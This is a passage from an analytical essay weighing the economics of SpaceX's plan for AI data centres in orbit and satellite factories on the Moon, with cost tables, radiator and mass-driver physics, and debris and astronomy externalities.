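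Robots greatly weaken the last limit, that a zone ends when the operation does. Keeping astronauts on a ridge just to hold it would be extremely expensive, but a few machines that repair each other could stay for decades, and one slow digger might be enough to claim that the operation was still under way. So an expanding robot base could probably hold the best sunlit sites, and charge others for power or access, without breaking any clear rule.

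States could prevent this by limiting the size of a zone and requiring a minimum level of activity to keep it. Satellite law already has a similar rule, under which SpaceX can lose its rights to Starmind's orbits if it doesn't fill them on time. On the Moon, no operator has a deadline to use a site or give it up.

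## Whether computing in orbit can pay

A licence for a sunlit orbit is worth only what the operator can earn there. SpaceX's case for running AI more cheaply in orbit than on the ground rests on five claims:

1. AI companies will want more computing than power supplies and permits on Earth allow.
2. Solar panels in the right orbit yield several times as much energy as panels on the ground.
3. Launch will become cheap.
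4. Chips can survive in space and shed their heat.
5. Customers will accept computing that runs in orbit.

The list says nothing about the cost of building the satellites, which matters about as much as the cost of launching them.

### Whether Earth runs short of power

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 950 in 2030, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. That is an average draw of 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 108 in 2030. A million AI1 satellites drawing 120 kilowatts each would need 120 gigawatts, more than twice the 2025 average. At 175 kilowatts each, they would need 175 gigawatts, more than three times that average.

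New data centres in the United States wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) in *To Boldly Go*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. But they also find that AI companies currently lack chips, not power, and expect this to last for the next few years. Moving to orbit would not relieve a chip shortage, because satellites need chips too. SpaceX acknowledges in its share filing that orbital computing at scale would take far more chips than the company can get now.

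Bypassing the grid on Earth also adds little to the cost of computing. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of grid-powered computing costs $37.6 billion over five years, including chips. The total is $36.8 billion with on-site solar panels and gas backup, and $42.5 billion with enough batteries to do without the grid. A company would therefore pay at most 13% more to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A reader of Forethought's study objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that companies can also build in another country, but have hardly any choice of who licenses their launches and radio frequencies.

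Computing in orbit might still have an advantage in speed. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip start-up Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX doesn't have to be cheaper than builders on Earth, only faster. This would be a good argument if chips were sitting unused for lack of electricity. Nishball and colleagues model such a scenario, in which construction on Earth peaks in 2028 and stays low for decades. Orbit then comes close to matching Earth's costs by the early 2030s, compared with about 2040 in their main scenario. But their finding about the chip shortage suggests that we aren't in that situation yet.

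### What free sunlight is worth

A solar panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much energy a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher. SpaceX's lower figure is also plausible, but both apply only to orbits that are almost always sunlit. Estimates of how many satellites fit in low Earth orbit range from about 100,000 to more than a million, according to Nishball and colleagues, so a constellation of a million probably couldn't keep them all in these sunlit orbits. Satellites elsewhere would need larger panels and more batteries.

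The amount of money the sunlight saves matters more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year for each kilowatt of power they use, or $2.85 to $15 per watt over five years. Forethought estimates that the chips and servers cost $25.60 per watt, and that everything else in a grid-powered data centre, including electricity, cooling, the building and staff, adds $12. So even a satellite that cost nothing to build and launch would reduce the total by only about a third.

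### The price of launch

Google's paper is the usual source for the claim that orbital computing becomes viable at a launch price of $200 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the example of a recent Starlink satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms, has solar panels that generate about 28 kilowatts, and lasts five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs roughly $810 per kilowatt per year, which is within the range data centres on Earth pay for electricity. At $3,600 per kilogram, their price for Falcon 9, the launch costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year.

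This calculation compares the cost of launching a power supply with an electricity bill. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and the Starlink model carries no AI servers or large radiators. The team writes that this isn't a full economic analysis. A launch price of $200 is no longer prohibitive, but that doesn't mean orbital computing pays.

The team also estimates when the price could fall that far. SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. Going from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 to $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. Starship could carry that in about 1,800 flights of 200 tonnes each, which the team thinks SpaceX could complete by around 2035. The trend is a weak guide because it covers only a few types of rocket, and the mass required is far more than the 2,213 tonnes SpaceX launched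 in 2025.

Forethought starts from the cost of the rocket instead. It assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and a few million more per flight:

- If SpaceX discards both stages after each flight, launch costs about $475 per kilogram.
- If it flies each booster ten times and discards the ship, the cost is $228.
- If it flies both stages ten times, the cost is $93.

These figures assume 150 to 200 tonnes of cargo. With the current version's 100 tonnes, flying each stage ten times would give a cost of $140. Reaching $200 therefore requires SpaceX to reuse the ship, which it has yet to do, but not the airline-like operations that Musk describes. SpaceX warns in its filing that AI satellites at scale need full reuse of Starship "to be economically compelling".

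### Heat and weight

In a vacuum, a satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it. The power it radiates is:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates), σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), A is the radiating area and T is the temperature in kelvin.

A satellite with a flat radiator of 110 square metres, radiating from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9, would have to run the radiator at about 80°C to shed 175 kilowatts. For the AI1's 120 kilowatts, 48°C would be enough. The Earth's infrared glow might add 15 kilowatts to the AI1's load, which would raise the required temperature to about 58°C.

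According to Forethought, modern chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85°C, and the coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. The radiator in the example would therefore be too small for 175 kilowatts and only just large enough for 120 kilowatts. A radiator of about 160 square metres could shed 175 kilowatts at 58°C, so this isn't a fundamental obstacle, but a larger radiator weighs more.

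The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, an AI1 would need nine tonnes of radiator. Forethought expects thin carbon-fibre panels, which nobody has flown, to shed 175 watts per kilogram. That would cut the radiator's mass to about 700 kilograms, still around a third of the two tonnes that an AI1 should weigh. The rest has to cover the solar panels, chips, engines and structure.

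Turyshev (2026), a physicist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated the mass of a complete satellite in more detail in *Orbital Data Centers*. The paper finds that one megawatt of computing needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. The panels, batteries and radiators together weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt, and the whole satellite weighs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

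SpaceX's ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton means 14 kilograms per kilowatt. Other estimates are much closer to Turyshev's. In a Forethought scenario, 1,095 Starship flights carry four gigawatts, which implies about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, and the launch cost in Nishball and colleagues' study implies about 33. The Starlink satellite in Google's calculation weighs 21 kilograms per kilowatt of panel power. SpaceX is promising a satellite that is lighter for its power than the one it flies now, even with AI servers and large radiators. It hasn't flown an AI1, though it has built more satellites than anyone else and may have found a way.

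The difference also explains why some launch estimates look so low. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the launch bill for a gigawatt at $2 billion, which it calls "modest" next to the cost of a data centre on Earth. It assumes a price of $200 per kilogram and uses Musk's figure of 10,000 tonnes for the mass. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the bill would be $8 billion.

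### Chips that nobody can repair

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam that imitated the radiation in orbit. A shielded chip in orbit should receive about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, but no chip failed permanently even at 15,000, the highest dose tested, so permanent radiation damage looks manageable.

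Silent errors, in which a particle changes a result without causing a crash, are a bigger problem. The chip made about one for every 17 rads of radiation, equivalent to about nine a year in orbit. For a chip that answers one question per second, that is roughly one wrong calculation in three million, which the team considers probably acceptable. But if 10,000 chips train a model together, an error occurs about every six minutes on one of them and can spread to the rest. The team says that training needs further study.

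Few AI chips have flown in space. Besides those on Google's prototype, an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, flew on the 60-kilogram satellite that Starcloud launched in November 2025. The chip ran a small Google model and trained a tiny language model on Shakespeare's works. In an earlier, less encouraging test, Hewlett Packard Enterprise kept an ordinary computer on the space station from 2017 to 2019, and nine of its 20 solid-state drives failed. The recent flights show that AI chips can work in orbit, but they are too short and too few to give a failure rate over five years.

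In February 2026, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called orbital data centres ridiculous under present conditions and said he didn't expect them to matter at scale this decade. He argued that launch costs far too much compared with power on Earth and that nobody can fix a broken chip in space. Musk is counting on Starship to lower launch costs. On repairs, he had said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast earlier that month that faulty chips mostly fail early, so SpaceX can find them on the ground, and that the rest are reliable. Both men have a commercial interest, since their companies compete in AI and Musk's also sells launches.

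The evidence on how much repair computers need is mixed. Forethought derives its loss rate of 9% a year from a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Nishball and colleagues estimate that 3 to 6% of chips a year need a person's attention. But Microsoft sealed more than 800 servers in a container on the seabed for two years and found that they failed at one eighth the rate of those on land. That supports Musk's view that computers can do without technicians, although servers on the seabed, unlike those in orbit, aren't exposed to cosmic radiation.

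Forethought adds 38%, the share lost after five years, to the cost of everything except the chips. This is too pessimistic because the loss builds up gradually. It averages only about 20% over the five years, and an operator could make up for that with 25% more satellites. Altman's second objection therefore makes orbital computing more expensive but doesn't rule it out, and his first objection is more serious.

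### Which customers could use it

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Google's design needs links of about ten terabits per second between satellites, while commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. To strengthen the received signal, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would fly the satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart. They have sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a laboratory bench, which is much easier than linking satellites flying in formation.

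Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is much easier. If a reply has 4,000 characters and takes 1,000 joules to compute, an AI1 could produce 120 replies a second and would have to send down less than four megabits per second, about as much as one video stream. Relaying a reply between satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds, according to Nishball and colleagues. That delay hardly matters if the model needs seconds to write the reply. Generating video would use more of the link's capacity.

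Turyshev considers two other uses credible sooner: processing data that satellites collect, so that they needn't send all of it to the ground, and computing inside a communications network that already has the links. Both markets are far too small for a million satellites. General computing for customers on Earth could use that many, but Turyshev concludes that it pays only if the satellites are cheap, busy and long-lived and exchange little data with the ground. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that Turyshev has since written further papers on launch, replacement and nuclear power for such satellites.

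### The cost per watt

The table compares a grid-powered data centre on Earth with four versions of an orbital one, in dollars per watt over five years. The costs of chips and of the data centre on Earth come from Forethought. The first orbital version assumes a launch cost of $1,500 per kilogram, Forethought's figure for today, and a satellite mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt. It also assumes that satellites cost $1,000 per kilogram to build, roughly what outside estimates imply for the first Starlink satellites. Each later version keeps the previous changes and adds one. The launch cost falls to $200 per kilogram, then the satellite mass falls to SpaceX's figure of 14 kilograms per kilowatt, and then the cost of building satellites falls to $300 per kilogram.

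| | Earth | Orbit today | Cheap launch | Lighter satellites | Cheaper satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Power, cooling, building and staff | 12.0 | | | | |
| Satellite with panels, radiators and links | | 40.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| Launch | | 60.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Extra satellites to cover failures | | 25.0 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
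| Total | 37.6 | 150.6 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 34.4 |

Orbit beats Earth only in the last column, and then by less than 10%. The table leaves out ground stations and the staff who operate the satellites, so the real margin would be smaller.

Most published studies of present costs give similar results. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a 30.5-kilowatt cluster initially costs $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on Earth, or about $134 and $46 per watt. Launch is the largest extra cost. They convert this to an hourly cost per chip of $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on Earth, after allowing for failures.

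The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity in orbit would cost $170 billion, three times as much as on Earth, as reported in Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers*. It adds that launch costs would have to fall by 70% for orbit to compete. That cut can't be enough by itself, because launch and satellites together account for only $100 billion of the $170 billion. Even if launch made up that entire share, a 70% cut would lower the total from $170 billion to $100 billion, compared with about $57 billion on Earth.

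The engineer Andrew McCalip's public cost model puts the cost at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on Earth, according to TechTarget. The Earth figure is lower than Forethought's estimate for the chips alone, so the model evidently leaves out the chips.

RenewEconomy's *Should we send data centres into orbit* estimates that an operator would need to charge $11.30 per watt per year but could get only about $8.50. An AI model built the cash-flow table and collected most of the numbers, so the estimate needs more checking than usual.

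Forethought's study is the most favourable of these to orbital computing. It estimates a cost of $48.2 billion per gigawatt in orbit with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, compared with $37.6 billion for the grid-powered data centre. It concludes that the result is by far most sensitive to launch cost, but its cheaper cases also assume lighter servers and better cooling. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, and with Forethought's 38% allowance for failures, the drop in launch cost from $250 to $100 accounts for about $8.5 billion of the $13.2 billion saving, and better satellites account for the rest.

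In the table, a satellite's weight matters more than the price of launch. Starting from today's costs, cheap launch alone saves $65 per watt and SpaceX's lighter satellite alone saves $81, because a lighter satellite costs less to build as well as to launch. Once both have happened, further cuts in the launch price save little. Cutting it from $200 to $50 per kilogram would save another $2.60 per watt, while cutting the cost of building satellites from $1,000 to $300 per kilogram would save about $12.

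On the same numbers, building and launching a satellite can cost at most $240 per kilogram in total if it is to match Earth's cost at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. With launch at $200, that leaves $40 per kilogram to build the satellite, which is far too little. At 14 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit is about $690. That leaves $490 to build the satellite, half the assumed cost of an early Starlink, which is difficult but conceivable in mass production. Turyshev gets a limit of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, where the upper end assumes that power, cooling and buildings on Earth cost $40 per watt instead of $10.

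Orbital computing would therefore need at least three large improvements within about two years to meet Musk's claim that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI computing by early 2029 at the latest. Forethought, whose estimate is at the optimistic end of the independent ones, expects orbital data centres to become competitive with today's data centres between 2029 and 2031 if Starship stays on schedule.

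SpaceX warned investors that its plans for orbital computing and for industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). This warning is weak evidence of what the company believes, since American law requires such warnings and they protect companies from lawsuits. SpaceX also warned that the satellites need a fully reusable Starship, which is more informative because it is more specific and agrees with the independent studies.

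### Replacing a million satellites

Keeping a million satellites in orbit would take about 550 replacements a day, or 11 Starship flights, if each satellite lasts five years. At SpaceX's target price, these launches would cost $74 billion a year.

The chips would cost far more. Replacing a fifth of the constellation's 120 gigawatts each year would take 24 gigawatts of new chips and servers, which at $25.60 per watt would cost about $610 billion. The satellites' panels, radiators and engines would burn up with the old chips. An operator on Earth who replaced chips at the same rate would spend as much on chips and servers, but could keep using the same buildings, which Forethought expects to last 20 years.

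An owner on Earth can also keep the chips longer. SpaceX states in its filing that its satellites will wear out before the computers inside them. If chips on Earth stayed useful for seven years, their cost would fall from $5.12 to $3.66 per watt per year. Over five years that saves $7.30 per watt, more than twice orbit's advantage in the last column of the table. Fast progress in chips would reduce this saving, because owners on Earth would want to replace their chips after five years anyway.

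### Costs that fall on others

The table covers only what the operator pays, but other satellite owners would bear part of the cost of debris. A dead satellite at 500 kilometres usually falls within several years, but at 800 kilometres, within the range planned for most of Starmind, it can stay up for more than a century. If 1% of the 200,000 satellites reaching the end of their lives each year failed before they could steer themselves down, SpaceX would leave 2,000 dead satellites in orbit annually. After ten years there would be 20,000, more than the number of working satellites today.

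Each satellite could hit something and create thousands of fragments. SpaceX writes that it doesn't usually insure its satellites, so it would pay for its own losses. It also warns that a cyberattack could set off a chain of collisions that makes whole orbits unusable. Other operators would lose those orbits too, and their governments could hardly prove fault if a fragment of unknown origin destroyed a satellite.

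In 2020 the economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine proposed charging operators an annual fee for the collision risk each satellite creates. They estimated that the right fee would reach about $235,000 per satellite by 2040. For an AI1, that is almost $2 a year per watt, or nearly $10 over five years. The fee would turn the advantage of about $3 in the table's last column into a loss of almost $7. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the economists didn't have a million satellites in mind, and a satellite that reliably removes itself from orbit ought to pay less.

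Astronomers would lose observations. A team led by NASA scientists estimated in 2025 that 560,000 satellites would leave trails in about 40% of the Hubble telescope's images and in more than 96% of those from three other space telescopes. The FCC has approved nearly twice that many satellites for Starmind. A lost image is hard to price, but taxpayers paid for most of these telescopes.

Data centres on Earth also harm others, because gas turbines pollute the air and cooling can use up scarce water. Forethought counts avoiding these harms as an advantage of orbit. A fair comparison would count the damage done by both kinds of data centre as a cost, but satellite operators currently pay no fee for the collision risk they create.

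## Whether satellites could be made on the Moon

An AI satellite's solar panels, radiators and frame make up most of its weight, and they are far simpler than its chips. SpaceX wants robots on the Moon to make these parts from regolith and combine them with chips from Earth. This makes sense if the parts cost less to make on the Moon than to launch from Earth. But SpaceX needs cheap launches to build the factory, and those would also make it cheaper to launch finished satellites from Earth.

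### SpaceX's case

In its share filing, SpaceX argues that lunar factories would move heavy, energy-intensive manufacturing off Earth and use the Moon's weak gravity to launch the satellites cheaply. It expects lunar material to provide "most of the mass" of each satellite. The company says a lunar presence would then allow "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth" and eventually a constellation of about a petawatt (a thousand terawatts). According to the Canadian space news site SpaceQ, Musk calls this the only mathematically viable way to expand orbital computing another thousandfold.

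On the August earnings call, Musk said that lunar industry could probably reach "1,000x the economy of Earth in terms of intelligence launched to space" (SpaceX, 2026). The comparison is hard to interpret because Earth's economy is not measured in launched computing.

The claim that growth beyond a terawatt a year needs the Moon is based on two ambitious targets, not a physical limit. Musk told investors that Starship would probably carry 10 million tons a year eventually, which would take about 270 flights a day with the current Starship. The filing gives a target of 100 kilowatts per ton, so 10 million tons would provide one terawatt. At Turyshev's 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, the same tonnage would provide only 170 to 290 gigawatts.

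Damage to the ozone layer might set a firmer limit on launches from Earth. Metzger (2023), in *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant*, notes that Musk's plan for settling Mars would need perhaps seven times the launch rate at which researchers predict significant damage. Governments might respond by capping launches or charging for them. A mass driver on the Moon would avoid this problem because it has no exhaust.

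SpaceX would need a lunar factory only after enormous success in orbit. One terawatt a year is about nine times the power that the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2030. SpaceX writes that 10 gigawatts a year would already be commercially attractive. If it met its own weight target, it could launch that much without a lunar factory, using about 1,000 Starship flights a year.

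### Which parts the Moon could supply

Published designs don't give a full list of parts by weight. Turyshev's figures imply that a 120-kilowatt satellite needs about 3.5 tonnes of panels, batteries and radiators (including coolant). The table assumes a total of 4.8 tonnes, or 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which is closer to independent estimates than SpaceX's figure for the AI1. The masses of the individual parts are rough estimates.

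| Part | Mass in kg | Elements on the Moon | How a factory could make it | From Earth in kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 2,000 | Plenty of silicon, aluminium and oxygen | Melt regolith, separate it with electric current, purify the silicon, make cells and glass | 100 |
| Radiators | 900 | Plenty of aluminium, little carbon for carbon fibre | Roll or cast aluminium | 50 |
| Coolant | 100 | Little nitrogen or hydrogen for ammonia | Extract both from polar ice, if there is enough | 100 |
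| Batteries | 480 | Very little lithium | No practical process | 480 |
| Structure | 450 | Plenty of aluminium, iron and titanium | Cast and machine metal | 0 |
| Wiring and power electronics | 250 | Aluminium can replace copper | Draw wire and insulate it with glass fibre | 125 |
| Chips, memory and circuit boards | 400 | Plenty of silicon, but not pure enough | Only with a complete chip plant | 400 |
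| Lasers, engines, fuel and sensors | 220 | Very little gallium, indium or xenon | No practical process | 220 |
| Total | 4,800 | | | 1,475 |

About 31% of the satellite's mass would come from Earth. In deep space, constant sunlight would make the batteries unnecessary and cut that share to 23%. SpaceX's claim that most of the mass could be lunar therefore looks reasonable, provided that a refinery on the Moon can match what Blue Origin has done with simulant in a laboratory.

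The weight of the computer is uncertain. Musk described it on the call as an optimised version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips. A similar, earlier Nvidia rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes on the ground, so the table's figures depend on SpaceX being able to remove most of that weight. If it can't, the imported share without batteries rises to 37%. The chips and servers would cost about $3 million per satellite at Forethought's prices, wherever SpaceX made the rest of the satellite.

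A lunar factory could make crude, heavy parts because each extra kilogram would take little more than regolith and electricity. For example, it could make radiators from aluminium, though they would weigh more than carbon-fibre ones. Heavier parts lower the imported share of a satellite's mass without reducing the amount imported, so imported mass per kilowatt is a better measure. In this example, it is 8.3 kilograms per kilowatt.

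At that rate, imports would limit the industry long before it grew a thousandfold. Landing one kilogram on the Moon takes about four in low Earth orbit, so if Starship launched 10 million tons to orbit a year, 2.5 million tons would reach the Moon, enough for 0.3 terawatts of satellites. To reach Musk's 500 terawatts with the same rockets, SpaceX would have to cut imports to five grams per kilowatt, roughly the weight of the bare silicon in today's AI chips. It would also need 500 times the chip output it hopes to reach at Terafab, the plant it is planning with Tesla and Intel. The thousandfold claim therefore seems to require making chips on the Moon. SpaceQ reports only that SpaceX would import them "initially".

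### How a mass driver works

A mass driver is a long row of electromagnetic coils. Each coil switches on as a carriage approaches and off as it passes, so the carriage keeps accelerating. At the end, the carriage releases its load and brakes, and the load flies on.

A load must reach 2.38 kilometres per second to escape the Moon. The minimum energy is v²/2, or 0.79 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Escaping from Earth's surface takes 17.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about 22 times as much, which agrees with the factor of 20 that Matthews gave Gerut. The launch needs little electricity compared with smelting aluminium, which takes about 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

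The length of the track is v²/(2a), where a is the acceleration. The table applies this to the 4.3-tonne satellite without batteries, ignoring the carriage, energy losses and the extra track for braking:

| Acceleration, in multiples of Earth's gravity | Track length | Time on the track | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 km | 24 seconds | 1 gigawatt |
| 100 | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 10 gigawatts |
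| 1,000 | 290 m | 0.24 seconds | 100 gigawatts |

No power plant on the Moon could supply such peaks directly, so the track would need a way to store energy between launches. The electromagnetic catapult on America's newest aircraft carrier can deliver about 120 megajoules per launch. The satellite would need a hundred times as much energy and would leave the track about 35 times as fast as a fighter jet leaves the catapult.

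At 100 times Earth's gravity, the folded satellite would press on its supports as if it weighed 430 tonnes. The electronics could probably survive this, because those in guided artillery shells withstand more than 10,000 times Earth's gravity. Protecting almost 1,000 square metres of thin panels and radiators would be harder. SpaceX could strengthen them, which adds weight, or build the 29-kilometre track. If a metre of track weighed half a tonne, the long track would weigh 14,500 tonnes and the short one 1,450. Even the short one would weigh nearly ten times as much as the cargo that NASA plans to land in the third phase of its Moon Base.

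Blocks of metal or glass could withstand an acceleration of 1,000 times Earth's gravity, so a much shorter track could launch raw material, as O'Neill proposed. But blocks have no engines to correct their course. A velocity error of one centimetre per second would make a block miss its target by about 2.6 kilometres after three days, and something would have to catch it. Robots in orbit would then have to do all the manufacturing planned for the lunar factory.

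A compromise would be to launch finished panels from the Moon in tight stacks and join them to the chips in space. The chips would no longer have to land on the Moon, which would save most of the cost of transporting them. However, robots would have to assemble large satellites in orbit, where ASTRA took seven months to complete one section of an antenna.

### When the Moon beats Earth

Metzger worked out a condition for when rocket fuel from the Moon costs less than fuel from Earth. Adapted to satellites, with imports added, it says that lunar production wins if:

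(K/L + G) / φ + U/L + m × G < d

- **L** is the price of launching one kilogram into low Earth orbit.
- **K** is the price of one kilogram of factory equipment.
- **G** is the number of kilograms in low orbit needed to land one on the Moon, about 4.
- **φ** is the number of kilograms of satellite that one kilogram of equipment makes in its lifetime.
- **U** is the upkeep per kilogram of satellite, including operators, spare parts and the mass driver.
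- **m** is the imported share of the satellite.
- **d** is the number of kilograms in low orbit needed to put one kilogram where the satellite will work.

The condition leaves out what the parts would cost to make on Earth, so it is somewhat too hard on the Moon.

For a satellite in low Earth orbit, d is 1. With 23% imports, m × G is 0.92, which leaves only 0.08 for the factory and its upkeep. A satellite from the Moon would also have to slow down to enter low orbit. Lunar production for low orbit therefore has almost no chance unless the imported share falls or robots add the chips in orbit.

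SpaceX intends the mass driver for deep space, where the Moon does much better. With an ordinary rocket, sending one kilogram there takes roughly 2.5 in low orbit. How well the Moon does then depends mainly on φ. The first set of equipment in Metzger and colleagues' 2016 model would have a φ of about 6 over its two-year life. The table assumes that equipment costs $5,000 per kilogram and upkeep $100 per kilogram of satellite:

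| φ | The Moon wins if launch to low orbit costs more than |
|---|---|
| 6 | $1,020 per kg |
| 30 | $185 per kg |
| Very high, because the factory makes its own equipment | $63 per kg |

Investors would need cheap launch to afford the factory, but the table also shows that cheap launch would make it unprofitable. A lower launch price reduces the cost of landing equipment and the cost of launching a rival satellite in the same proportion, without reducing the price of the equipment or the wages of its operators. With a φ of 6, the factory's satellites would cost less than those launched from Earth at today's $1,500 per kilogram, but more once Starship brought the launch price below about $1,000.

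A factory that made most of its own equipment would largely avoid this, because equipment prices on Earth would hardly affect it. This is the best economic reason for near self-replication. A cap on launches would also help the lunar factory, since customers would bid up the price of the remaining flights even if each one cost little to fly.

Lighter satellites from Earth would weaken the case for making them on the Moon. If SpaceX reaches 14 kilograms per kilowatt with the AI1, sending one to deep space would take 35 kilograms in low Earth orbit per kilowatt, compared with 33 for the parts imported for a lunar satellite. Unless those parts also became lighter, the Moon's advantage would almost disappear, even before counting the cost of the factory.

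### What lunar rocket fuel can teach us

Metzger asked whether robots could mine lunar ice and turn it into hydrogen and oxygen for rockets. Earlier studies disagreed about the cost. Jones and colleagues found lunar fuel 97% more expensive than fuel from Earth, while Bennett and colleagues reworked that study with larger equipment and got costs well below those of commercial transport from Earth. Metzger argues that some of the negative studies assumed inefficient transport or equipment and wrongly concluded that lunar mining in general was uneconomical.

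His argument starts with the share of its starting mass that a rocket can deliver to a high transfer orbit, which is about 2% from Earth and about 48%, or 24 times as much, from the Moon. Lunar fuel is therefore cheaper in that orbit if the Moon's disadvantages raise costs by less than a factor of 24. He concludes that one method, which heats the ground under a tent and collects the vapour, performs ten times better than it needs to, even for fuel sold in low Earth orbit. Digging up the ice is closer to the limit. Both results assume that the technologies work as their designers describe, and most are still at an early stage.

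Metzger also argues that cheap launch need not ruin lunar industry, because equipment needn't be extremely reliable if replacements are cheap to deliver. In his model, raising a mining rover's reliability from 78% to 96% multiplies its cost by eight. But accepting reliability below 78% saves only about 12%, so relaxing reliability helps the factory much less than cheap launch helps its rivals.

Metzger also argues that lunar fuel can sell even when it costs more than fuel launched from Earth. In his example, SpaceX earns a 50% mark-up by launching mining equipment for a customer instead of its own fuel, then buys lunar fuel for 40% more than launching it would have cost, which leaves it 10% ahead. But that profit offsets the higher price of only the first load. The equipment makes about 100 times its own mass in fuel, and buying the rest pays only if SpaceX has something more valuable than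 fuel to launch. Metzger expects SpaceX to have a glut of launch capacity at first.

Satellites are harder to make on the Moon than fuel. Fuel contains no imported parts, and its φ of about 100 is far above the φ of 6 for the first manufacturing equipment. Metzger's favourable result for fuel therefore doesn't apply to AI satellites. Lunar fuel could still help to make them, because landers that refuelled on the Moon would need less fuel from Earth, which would lower G.

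### Doubts about the sequence and the dates

Industry experts mostly doubt how soon lunar factories could be built, rather than whether they are physically possible. Cantrell told Gerut that the factories were "very feasible" and could become immensely profitable, but questioned whether he would live to see it. Matthews expects the factories to arrive in pieces for robots to assemble, and warns that charged lunar dust jumps onto solar panels and weakens them. This would reduce the power available to the factory for making more panels.

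Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, supports the plan. He told Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that launching from the Moon would save fuel, which he called the most expensive part of a launch. But SpaceX says in its filing that reuse could lower launch costs until they approach the cost of fuel, which means that fuel is not most of the cost today. If SpaceX succeeds, launching from the Moon would save much less money.

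Besides giving no dates, SpaceX has disclosed no investment figure for the lunar factories, according to eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026). In *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, Zitelmann (2026) is confident that Musk will find ways to make money in space but wants more detail. He quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter, who fears that SpaceX will squander Starlink's profits on sending people to Mars. Spending those profits on a lunar factory raises the same concern.

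According to SpaceQ, SpaceX expects to be building one gigawatt of satellites a year on Earth by late 2027, and then wants to increase production tenfold every year for a decade. Three such increases would bring it to a terawatt a year in late 2030, when further growth would supposedly require making satellites on the Moon. Ten would mean adding over 50 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth each year. But NASA plans to have landed just 64 tonnes of cargo for its Moon Base by 2032.

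Based on the estimates above, a factory that made a terawatt of satellites a year would produce about 28 million tonnes of lunar parts annually. If the parts took as much energy per tonne as smelting aluminium, the factory would use about 45 gigawatts around the clock. Solar panels of 20% efficiency would have to cover about 165 square kilometres in constant sunlight to supply that, far more than the bright ridges near the poles are likely to hold. Most of the industry would then have to work through two-week nights, so Cantrell is probably right that it would need nuclear power.

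Solar panels for use on the Moon itself would be a much more plausible first product. They need no mass driver or AI chips. Panels from Earth would have to be landed on the Moon, so d would be 4 instead of 1 or 2.5. If 5% of each lunar panel came from Earth, then with the same equipment and upkeep costs and a φ of 6, lunar panels would be cheaper at any launch price above about $300 per kilogram.

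## What kind of economy orbital computing would create

Solar panels for use on the Moon would need buyers there, and today the only likely ones are space agencies. The space economy consists of all paid activity that makes, runs or uses equipment in space, but it sells nearly everything to people on Earth. Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) puts its size at $686 billion in 2025, 12% more than in 2024:

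| Part | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Navigation and timing services | 279.9 |
| Government space budgets | 141 |
| Ground stations and devices, mostly satellite-navigation receivers | 139.8 |
| Satellite television and radio | 72.8 |
| Satellite communications | 28.4 |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 10.4 |
| Commercial launches | 6.2 |
| Earth observation | 4.3 |
| Insurance, human spaceflight, servicing in orbit and lunar services | 2.0 |
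| Total as published | 686 |

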